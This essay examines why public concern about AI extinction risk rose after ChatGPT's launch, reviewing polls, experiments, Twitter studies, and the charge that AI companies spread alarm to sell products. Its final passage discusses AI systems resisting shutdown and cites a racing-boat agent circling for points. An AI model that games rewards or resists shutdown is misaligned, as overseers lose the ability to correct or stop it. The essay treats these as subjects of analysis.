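In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) directly tested the effect of using ChatGPT. In July 2023 they randomly assigned 1,041 working-age British adults to two groups and gave both the same three tasks: improving a badly written email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing essays were, and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged one group to use ChatGPT and told the other not to.

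Afterwards, 39% of the people encouraged to use ChatGPT agreed that AI poses a serious threat to humanity, compared with 49% of those who had worked without it. Allowing for the margin of error, the true difference is between 4 and 16 points. The ChatGPT group was also less supportive of government limits on AI (58% compared with 67%) and no more afraid of losing their jobs to AI.

Everyone in the experiment already had a ChatGPT account, and although 23% said they never used it, most had used it before. The tasks also suited ChatGPT, and participants answered the questions straight afterwards. Somebody whose first long chat went like Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing might have answered differently. The effect may not last either. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government*, fear for one's own job may grow as more companies adopt the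 technology. Still, direct use can only explain the 2023 rise if it made people more worried, and in this experiment it made them less worried.

Too few people had tried ChatGPT in any case. To find participants, YouGov asked 34,211 people between 14 April and 4 May 2023 whether they had ever used it, and 82% had not. Four weeks later, YouGov's survey on human extinction found that support for a government plan on AI had risen 21 points since January 2022, from 43% to 64%. Suppose that use frightened every single user who did not already want a plan. That would add at most

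18% × (100% − 43%) ≈ 10 points

or half the actual rise. (Some people will have tried ChatGPT in the weeks between the two surveys, which raises the ceiling a little.)

Comparing users with non-users in a single poll can be misleading, as a Danish study shows. In *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025) asked the same 5,899 people the same question shortly before ChatGPT's launch and again in 2024.

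| Isaksen and colleagues, Denmark: AI in healthcare | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **People who had tried ChatGPT by 2024** | | |
| See mainly benefits | 61.5% | 55.7% |
| See mainly risks | 2.7% | 7.2% |
| **People who had not** | | |
| See mainly benefits | 35.1% | 29.3% |
| See mainly risks | 3.5% | 6.6% |

People who later used ChatGPT were already much more favourable to AI than non-users before it existed. The gap between the groups was 26 points in both 2022 and 2024, so the 2024 figure alone could wrongly suggest that ChatGPT caused it. In YouGov's American poll of April 2023, frequent users of AI tools were more worried about extinction than people who never used them, but they may already have been more worried before they started using the tools.

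The share of Danish participants who saw mainly benefits in AI fell over time by 5.8 points among both ChatGPT users and non-users, and a quarter of the non-users had never heard of ChatGPT. Using it may have weakened this trend for some people. Among those who were unsure in 2022, users had about three times the odds of switching to "mainly benefits" as non-users, after Isaksen and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes. The participants were 65 on average and nearly half had diabetes, so they are not typical of Danes. They were also asked about healthcare, which is very different from extinction.

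### People who had only heard about it

Acceptance of AI also fell in Switzerland. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 1,500 people in early 2022 and about 1,500 others in July and August 2023. It asked whether they would accept an AI making seven kinds of decision, such as granting a loan, choosing whom to interview for a job or releasing a prisoner. Averaged over the seven, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. The share wanting only humans to decide rose from 18% to 26%.

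In the second survey, 55% of respondents had never tried ChatGPT, although nearly all had heard of it. Trying it would also give people little reason to object to AI releasing prisoners or setting insurance premiums, since ChatGPT does neither. A general change of mood fits the results better, and the share of Swiss news that mentioned AI had roughly tripled. People with less education became more critical, while university graduates hardly changed their minds. In the Danish study, people with less education were also less likely to have tried ChatGPT. If the same was true in Switzerland, the group whose opinion of AI fell most was less likely to have used ChatGPT.

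Before answering, the Swiss respondents read an explanation that told them not to consider machines smarter than people, such as Skynet from the *Terminator* films. Their answers therefore show growing resistance to ordinary uses of AI, but not whether fear of an AI takeover also grew.

In the United States, Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* breaks down the 14-point rise by how much people had heard about AI. Among those who had heard a lot, the share more concerned than excited rose 16 points, from 31% in December 2022 to 47% in August 2023. Among those who had heard a little, it rose 19 points, to 58%.

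Some of this could be an illusion. People who had heard a lot grew from 26% to 33% of adults, so worried newcomers could have raised the group's average without anyone in it changing their mind. But suppose that nobody left the group and that every one of the newcomers was more concerned than excited. The group's figure would then have reached only

(26 × 0.31 + 7) / 33 ≈ 46%

which is still short of 47%, and it is hardly likely that all the newcomers felt that way. Many people who were already following AI in December must have become more concerned by August.

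In Pew's surveys, concern did not rise most among the people who had heard most about AI, which is evidence against a simple version of the news explanation. Monmouth's polls likewise found about as much worry among people who had heard little about AI as among those who had heard a lot. But people who said they had heard "a little" in August had probably heard more than those who said so in December, because AI had become much harder to avoid. People who only skim headlines may also see the alarming ones and miss routine product news. Unlike ChatGPT itself, the news reached nearly everybody, which fits Pew's breakdown.

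### Comparing countries

Countries where fewer people use chatbots could offer another test, although people can discuss chatbots without having easy access to them. People in mainland China could reach ChatGPT only through workarounds, yet *Last Week with ChatGPT* (Tian, Tong and colleagues, 2023) collected 145,219 posts about it from the Chinese platform Weibo in the five months after its launch. Per month, that was about 16 times the number for Ernie Bot, the local alternative. Most posts were neutral, and the tone became more favourable after GPT-4 came out. The more capable model evidently did not alarm these users, but the study searched mainly for posts about education and working with AI, which left out many other topics.

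Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) cites an Ipsos survey of many countries in which 52% of people said in May and June 2023 that AI products made them nervous, up 13 percentage points from the year before. Nobody seems to have compared each country's rise with the share of its people using chatbots. Even that comparison might not separate the effect of chatbot use from that of media coverage, because the countries with the most users may also have had the most coverage.

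### What happened on Twitter

People on Twitter talked about AI far more after ChatGPT's launch, but not more negatively. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* used a random sample of English-language tweets tagged as being about AI, and found that the number of people posting them was steady until December 2022 and then climbed fast. It found no lasting trend in the tweets' average tone, and attributed a brief improvement in early 2023 to people promoting cryptocurrency.

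The researchers also followed 3,000 individual users for 60 days before and after their first mention of a generative AI tool. After that mention, users posted about AI more often, but the researchers found no change in their tone. They measured tone with a program that was right only about three-quarters of the time in a check on 99 tweets, so they could have missed a small shift.

The random sample runs to April 2023, so it covers the months when much of the American shift seems to have happened, but not the extinction statement of 30 May.

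*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) covers only tweets about ChatGPT, 3.8 million of them from its first two months. The tweets became more critical over that period, mainly because sceptics joined the discussion later, while early users mostly kept their initial views. Programmers and other technical people tended to post first and favourably, and people who write for a living came later and were less favourable.

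In both studies, few people on Twitter visibly changed their minds. This seems to conflict with polls in which many Americans did, but people who tweet about AI had mostly formed an opinion of it already. Pollsters interview a cross-section of the public each time, including people who never post, so people who join the discussion late can't create a false trend in polls as they can on Twitter.

### Experiments with warnings

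The largest experimental test of how warnings about AI affect people is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

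Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. The existential headlines raised the rating for existential risks by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the effect was 0.31 points. This is roughly half the effect on the shorter scale, relative to each scale's length. It was no longer significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

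Warnings about extinction modestly raise fear of extinction. They don't reliably lower concern about present harms, as critics had feared they would. The first experiment found a small rise of 0.18 in ratings of those harms, but the third gave only weak support for it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this result is about individuals, and that warnings might still draw money or regulators' attention away from present harms.

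There is no sound way to convert a quarter of a step on this scale into points in a YouGov poll. The 2024 participants, including the control group, had already lived through a year of such headlines, so the same words might have had a larger effect in March 2023, when they were new to many people. On the other hand, the effect might be smaller outside the experiment, because participants read five headlines in a row and answered at once, while an ordinary reader might see one and be polled three weeks later.

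A longer argument can change some people's views more. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The event lasted about an hour, including a conversation in which the host raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after.

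Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. That overstates the change, because the survey offered broad bands and the median crossed from one to the next. The mean rose by only 6 points, to 57%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. People who were new to the argument changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had previously heard a little about it, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two gave a lower estimate and none gave a higher one.

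The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before Soares began, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a July 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same sentence, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The audience was therefore unusually ready to be persuaded. No comparison group heard a different talk, Soares both gave the talk and co-authored the survey, and people answered the second time with his argument fresh in their minds. The survey is decent evidence that an hour of argument can shift the views of interested newcomers, but in 2023 most people probably came across the warnings only in passing.

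### Why two polls before the launch are too few

Researchers often study a sudden event with an interrupted time series. They take repeated readings before the event, fit a trend to them, extend it past the event and measure how far the later readings depart from it. In its simplest form,

concern = a + b × time + c × after + error

where "after" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The number b is the trend that was already under way, and c is the jump.

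Two Pew readings can serve as the baseline, 37% in November 2021 and 38% in mid-December 2022. Extending the line through them gives about 39% for early August 2023. The actual figure was 52%, so c is about 13 points.

A line through two data points always fits perfectly, so it can't show how much opinion varies between polls for no particular reason. Researchers need to know that to judge whether 13 points is unusual. In YouGov's American polls, concern about AI ending humanity fell by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, with no single event to explain it. It would still be surprising if a 14-point rise in under eight months had nothing to do with the biggest AI story in years, but the polls alone are not enough to calculate a reliable margin of error for the estimate. The Twitter researchers, who used a similar method, had 60 daily readings on each side of the break.

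To separate the causes, pollsters would have had to ask the question every week or two through the winter and spring. Any effect of the launch should then have appeared by January, any effect of GPT-4 in the second half of March, and any effect of the letter in April. More polls before the launch would not have helped, because the calculation gives a single jump for everything that happened between December and August.

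A survey already under way when news breaks can sometimes serve the same purpose, because researchers can compare people who answered just before the news with those who answered just after. The 2023 survey of American local officials ran from 9 May to 20 June, and the extinction statement was released during that period. But the survey had only 504 respondents. Even if half had answered before the statement and half after, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 9 percentage points. Officials who reply promptly may also differ from those who need reminding.

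In the same survey, officials became more pessimistic between 2022 and 2023 about AI's overall effect by 2100 and more supportive of regulation. But Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in how officials expected AI to affect particular things, such as jobs, surveillance or the chance of war, over the next few decades. Each official saw only some of those questions, which makes small shifts hard to detect. If the result is right, officials became more pessimistic about AI in general without changing their expectations about its specific effects, and a wave of news could easily have caused that.

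### If ChatGPT had not come out

One way to imagine 2023 without ChatGPT is to remove only that product and leave its rivals. Google already had LaMDA, and the methods behind ChatGPT were publicly known, so another company would probably have released something similar within a year or two. In that case, ChatGPT mainly affected the timing of the rise in concern.

Whatever raised concern would have had to be a chatbot or something equally striking, because other kinds of generative AI reached the public first and concern did not change. Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, came out in August 2022, and OpenAI opened DALL·E to everyone in September. Pew still found no change by mid-December. Counts in *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* show that people talked much less about the earlier systems than about ChatGPT.

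| Tool | Release | English-language tweets by 26 March 2023 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 30,397 | 20 |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 237,190 | 230 |
| Midjourney (pictures) | March 2022 | 350,419 | 900 |
| Stable Diffusion (pictures) | August 2022 | 230,264 | 1,100 |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 1,751,065 | 15,000 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 245,174 | 19,000 |

Daily averages favour new tools, because tweeting about them has not had time to decline, and GPT-4 also benefited from the audience ChatGPT had already attracted. Even so, ChatGPT drew about fourteen times as many tweets a day as Stable Diffusion, which was only three months older. Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest three reasons why ChatGPT drew more tweets than the image generators: more jobs involve writing than drawing, people find machine-written text harder to recognise than machine-made pictures, and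 Microsoft's backing made the product look serious.

Conversely, without any public chatbots, the warnings would probably have drawn much less notice. Many readers learned of AI Impacts' August 2022 survey of researchers only once chatbots had become news, although its findings had not changed. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) likewise argues that ChatGPT drew interest and investment to generative AI, and that concern about existential risk followed.

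Without ChatGPT, some of the warnings would not have existed, such as the March letter's call for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Hinton might still have spoken out, since Google's unreleased models had also impressed him. Warnings can make the news with no product behind them, as Stephen Hawking's did in 2014, but earlier warnings like his had not influenced governments or kept people searching for AI for very long.

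If people paid attention to the warnings largely because of ChatGPT, there is no correct way to divide the rise between the two. As an invented example, suppose ChatGPT and its coverage alone would have raised concern by 8 points, the warnings alone by 1, and both together by 14. Removing ChatGPT would then reduce the rise by 13 points, and removing the warnings would reduce it by 6. Those reductions add up to 19 rather than 14 because 5 of the points required both causes and are counted twice. A figure such as "ChatGPT caused 60% of the rise" depends on how those 5 points are assigned, which no poll could settle.

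## Whether AI companies spread the alarm to sell their products

Some of the people who warned about extinction in 2023 ran the companies that made the chatbots, and critics concluded that the warnings were a kind of advertising. The fear is decades older than the companies, though people who shared it founded OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' leaders amplified it, but their most prominent joint warning came after much of the shift in American opinion. The companies probably gained prestige and political access from the alarm, though it may since have harmed them too.

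### The charge

In February 2021 Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes passages in which Vinsel describes critics who repeat sellers' claims of extraordinary change but replace the benefits with dangers. Anyone persuaded by such criticism has also accepted the sales claim that the technology is as powerful as its makers say.

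Vinsel was writing mainly about journalists and academics, including researchers who won grants to study the risks of one new technology after another. The idea that companies frighten people about *their own* products extends Vinsel's argument.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, criticised the pause letter of March 2023 along similar lines. ("Stochastic Parrots" is their 2021 paper on the harms of language models.) They supported some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks on AI-generated media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. In their view, talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what chatbots can do, which leads people to trust the output too readily, and shifts blame from the companies to the machines. They wanted attention on harms already happening, including data theft, the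 exploitation of workers and the concentration of power.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is unlikely to have been advertising AI, since it sells none and its open letter had asked the companies for a six-month pause. But its donors had interests of their own. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, the Musk Foundation was a major donor, and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, said the letter set out a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI". Elon Musk signed the letter in March, and by July he was racing OpenAI to build a superintelligent AI (Hagy, 2023). A pause could have helped him catch up.

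Other critics criticised the companies directly. Heaven interviewed several of them in June 2023 for *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, and Low (2023) reposted their answers in *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme*. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, said that if you want people to think your work is powerful, "it's a good idea to make them fear it". Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, thought it significant to "cast yourself as the creator" of something that might be more powerful than people. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society suspected a political motive, because regulators were about to act and a company can agree with them about a hypothetical superintelligence without giving up any current business.

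Bender and Hanna (2025) make the most sweeping version of this charge in *The AI Con*. They call talk of "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity, a "ruse" that distracts people from daily harms and makes the builders look powerful, "if not godlike". Bender had already told a congressional committee that such talk was "a deflection and a distraction" in *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender* (2023). The experiments on extinction headlines found no reliable drop in people's concern about present harms, which counts against the claim that such talk distracts people but not against the claim that it works as advertising.

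AI companies could use alarm to sell their products without lying about the risk. Bender and Hanna allow that sellers sometimes believe their own marketing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be sincere and correct and still be an advertisement. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) accepts that the insiders mean what they say, but argues that the risk serves as a justification for building the dangerous machine and raising a great deal of money, because if somebody is going to build it, careful people should do it first.

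This makes the charge hard to refute, because showing that the executives were sincere doesn't answer it. It also makes the charge much weaker than the popular version, in which executives spread alarm *in order to* sell. An unintended benefit to sales does little to explain why the public became worried.

### Who was worried before there was anything to sell

I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom published the main arguments between 1965 and 2014, and none of them was selling chatbots. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was already a New York Times best-seller when The New Yorker published *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), the month before OpenAI was announced. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute were small, with annual budgets of about $1 million each, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).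 Both relied on people who took the risk seriously, so they stood to gain from worry about AI, but not from selling it.

People who worked for large AI companies often dismissed concerns about AI risk. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, told an industry conference that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

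Sam Altman is a more awkward case. In a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI did not exist yet, but Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in startups, so he had experience selling technology. That June, he told a conference that AI would probably destroy the world, but that "there'll be great companies" before it did (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*). He was presumably half joking. By then he was discussing an AI laboratory with Musk.

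The chronology therefore rules out the claim that companies invented the fear to sell chatbots, although the fear and the companies did not develop independently.

### Shared founders, funders and staff

Emails about OpenAI's founding became public because Musk later sued the company. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces one that Altman sent on 25 May 2015. He had concluded that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a non-profit that would own the technology, with startup-like pay for the staff.

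In a November email that OpenAI has published, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the laboratory released anything that might compromise the safety of humanity. These were private messages that no customers were reading, so they are good evidence that the fear was real and shaped the plan. They also fit Jacobin's account closely, since the danger is the stated reason for building the technology.

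Altman seems more calculating in one message from June. In Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he suggests holding back a public letter about regulation until the new laboratory is under way, then releasing it with a message about the constraints the world needs. He expected more people to support the letter by then. Musk replied, "Agree on all". The exchange shows that, seven years before ChatGPT, a founder was thinking about how a safety message and a launch could help each other, but it doesn't show that he disbelieved the message.

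Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 helped cause the alarm. In a 2016 email quoted by Tom's Hardware, Musk worried that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", which suggests he feared a rival as much as the technology. Press reports at the time of the sale said that DeepMind's founders had made an ethics board a condition of it. This is the weakest of these links because it relies on those reports rather than on the contract.

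Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains why the foundation gave OpenAI $30 million. The grant bought no shares, but it put the foundation's director, Holden Karnofsky, on OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy said its case for the grant depended mainly on this partnership, and it hoped that close involvement with such an organisation would raise the "profile and legitimacy" of work on AI risk. So the donors wanted to spread the concern, though mostly among researchers and policymakers.

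The same page discloses that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The Amodeis went on to lead Anthropic. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, of $124 million, it described itself as an AI safety and research company and named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor. Tallinn had paid for the conference behind the 2015 open letter. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune Open Philanthropy spends. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, led the next round, of $580 million.

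Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* names Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried as the financiers behind hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk. Whether or not "hundreds" is right, all three also invested in Anthropic. The critics' best evidence is that some of the people who paid for warnings about advanced AI also owned part of a company that builds it.

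But Tallinn was funding work on AI risk at least six years before Anthropic existed. In the cases with good records, people became worried before they started or funded companies, so the companies didn't create their worry. It is still fair to call the result a conflict of interest, and to ask whether a field so close to the companies was too gentle with them.

### How far company leaders amplified it

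Goudarzi (2023) reported that Altman and Hassabis were among the signatories of the extinction statement of 30 May 2023. Their names helped make it front-page news because it was newsworthy that the makers of AI were themselves worried. However, a non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, wrote the text. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Heaven that the group chose "risk of extinction" over "existential risk" because it wanted a phrase that people could not interpret as they pleased.

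The statement came too late to explain much of the rise in American concern, but it may have had more effect in Britain. Altman had also been making similar remarks for years. Some of the spring's coverage surely quoted company leaders, though nobody seems to have counted how often.

The organised campaign mainly tried to persuade elite institutions, rather than the public, to take existential risk seriously. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on this over about a decade. It produced recruits for AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. In April 2026, making videos for ordinary people was still a change of strategy. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, so if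 the campaign was meant as advertising to the public, it was not very successful.

The industry was also divided. If spreading alarm helped sell AI, it should have been common among people selling AI, but several of them rejected the alarm.

| Views on extinction risk in 2023 | Treated it as serious | Doubted or dismissed it |
|---|---|---|
| Working for a company that built AI | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Yann LeCun (Meta), Aidan Gomez (Cohere), Andrew Ng (Landing AI) |
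| Not working for one | Geoffrey Hinton (after leaving Google), Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker |

The table lists well-known people, not a representative sample, so it can't show which view was more common. It does show that working for an AI company did not determine what a person said. Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, called the subject "an absurd use of our time". LeCun spoke of "apocalyptic cults", according to The Decoder. Ng told Heaven in June that he was keeping an open mind but struggled to see how AI could lead to extinction. In a Halloween issue of his newsletter, The Batch, he called such claims sensationalist and warned that they would cause serious harm.

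Companies can also benefit from playing down the danger. In February 2023, LeCun (2023) recommended Vinsel's essay on criti-hype as an excellent paper. A company that wants to release its models without new restrictions has a reason to welcome the argument that fear of AI is only hype, just as a company raising money has a reason to welcome the fear.

### Who gained and who paid

Company leaders almost certainly gained access to politicians. Three of them met the British prime minister in the week before the extinction statement. A firm that governments trust to manage a dangerous technology gets to help write the rules for it.

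It is harder to establish that the companies gained financially from their warnings. Serazio points to the hundreds of billions of dollars invested since the pause letter, and to the trillion-dollar stock-market flotations that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering in October 2026. Marx (2026) also argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of disaster impress investors. That is plausible, but investors also had revenue and working products to judge by, and ChatGPT was hugely popular before the pause letter came out. To show that fear raised the price investors paid, someone would have to compare similar companies that did and didn't warn of disaster.

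Alarm also has costs, some of which have arrived:

- **Lawsuits.** Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, accusing them of putting commercial interests ahead of the public good. The emails about protecting humanity became part of the record, so the company's early promises supplied material for a case against it.
- **Regulators.** In June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive suspending all access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which lasted until 1 July. It would be too simple to blame Anthropic's own warnings, but a company that describes its models as dangerous makes it easier for officials to treat them that way.
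- **Public hostility.** In April 2026 a man attacked a gate with a Molotov cocktail, which Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, reported as a sign that opposition to AI was turning violent. Jobs and data centres also make people angry, so fear of extinction explains only some of the hostility, at most.

These costs came years after the 2023 statements, so we can't infer from them what anyone intended at the time. But they make it less likely that alarm is simply good for business.

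Anthropic's decision to delay its Mythos model can be read as caution or as marketing. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes how the company postponed the general release in April 2026 because the model could hack computer systems. It gave access only to selected corporations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so that they could prepare defences. A delay like this costs sales, but "too dangerous to release" is also memorable publicity, as critics said of GPT-2 in 2019, and early access appeals to large customers. In June Anthropic proposed a way to monitor and enforce an optional pause in AI development, which is harder to explain as a sales technique.

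Warnings from people who quit AI companies are better evidence of sincerity than warnings from those who stay. Hinton gave up his job at Google, but he could afford to. Bender and Hanna recall that he and two students had sold their company to Google at auction for $44 million. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 28-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic while it was considering going public, and wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, supported him and put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%.

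Critics were not persuaded. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complained that Coxon gave little detail about how the disaster would happen and that interviewers rarely asked. The complaint about detail is fair, because giving up a job shows that someone believes a claim but does not show that the claim is true.

### Why origin and motive don't settle whether the danger is real

A warning is evidence of danger only if people are more likely to give it when the danger exists. In terms of odds,

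odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. If a company would issue the same warning either way because warnings help it raise money, its warning gives you no reason to raise or lower that estimate. But suppose a well-informed employee is four times as likely to resign in protest if the danger is real. A resignation would then raise the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of about 31%. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how well the employee can judge the danger.

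Rejecting claims because of commercial motives would also discredit both sides of the debate. If OpenAI's interests refuted Altman's warnings, Meta's would refute LeCun's reassurances, and we would have to conclude that AI both is and isn't dangerous. Gebru and colleagues extend the suspicion to academics, whom they describe as largely dependent on Silicon Valley's money. That may be a good reason to discount everyone's testimony, but we would still have to assess their arguments.

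The concern's early origin doesn't show that it is correct either. Good's reasoning in 1965 can't have been meant to sell ChatGPT, but people can hold a mistaken belief for decades without a financial motive. Whittaker addressed the right question, which is what evidence there is, when she told Heaven that there was no more evidence for existential risk in 2023 than in 1950. But her claim goes too far, because by 2023 machines could write programs and hold a conversation, and a system needs abilities of that kind before it could be dangerous.

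Jacobin also argues, apart from the question of motive, that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has. In its account, researchers say that a model "wants" something because this helps them predict its output, and then they mistakenly treat the want as a real cause that could produce further wants, such as staying switched on. That mistake is a real risk in this literature, but pointing it out doesn't rule out the danger. The inequality behind the fear of machines resisting shutdown is about which actions make success more likely, and it can hold for a system with no inner life. OpenAI's racing boat didn't want anything in the human sense, but it still circled the lagoon for points. The danger depends on whether a system reliably chooses actions that lead to some result, including when people try to stop it, and researchers can test that by experiment.
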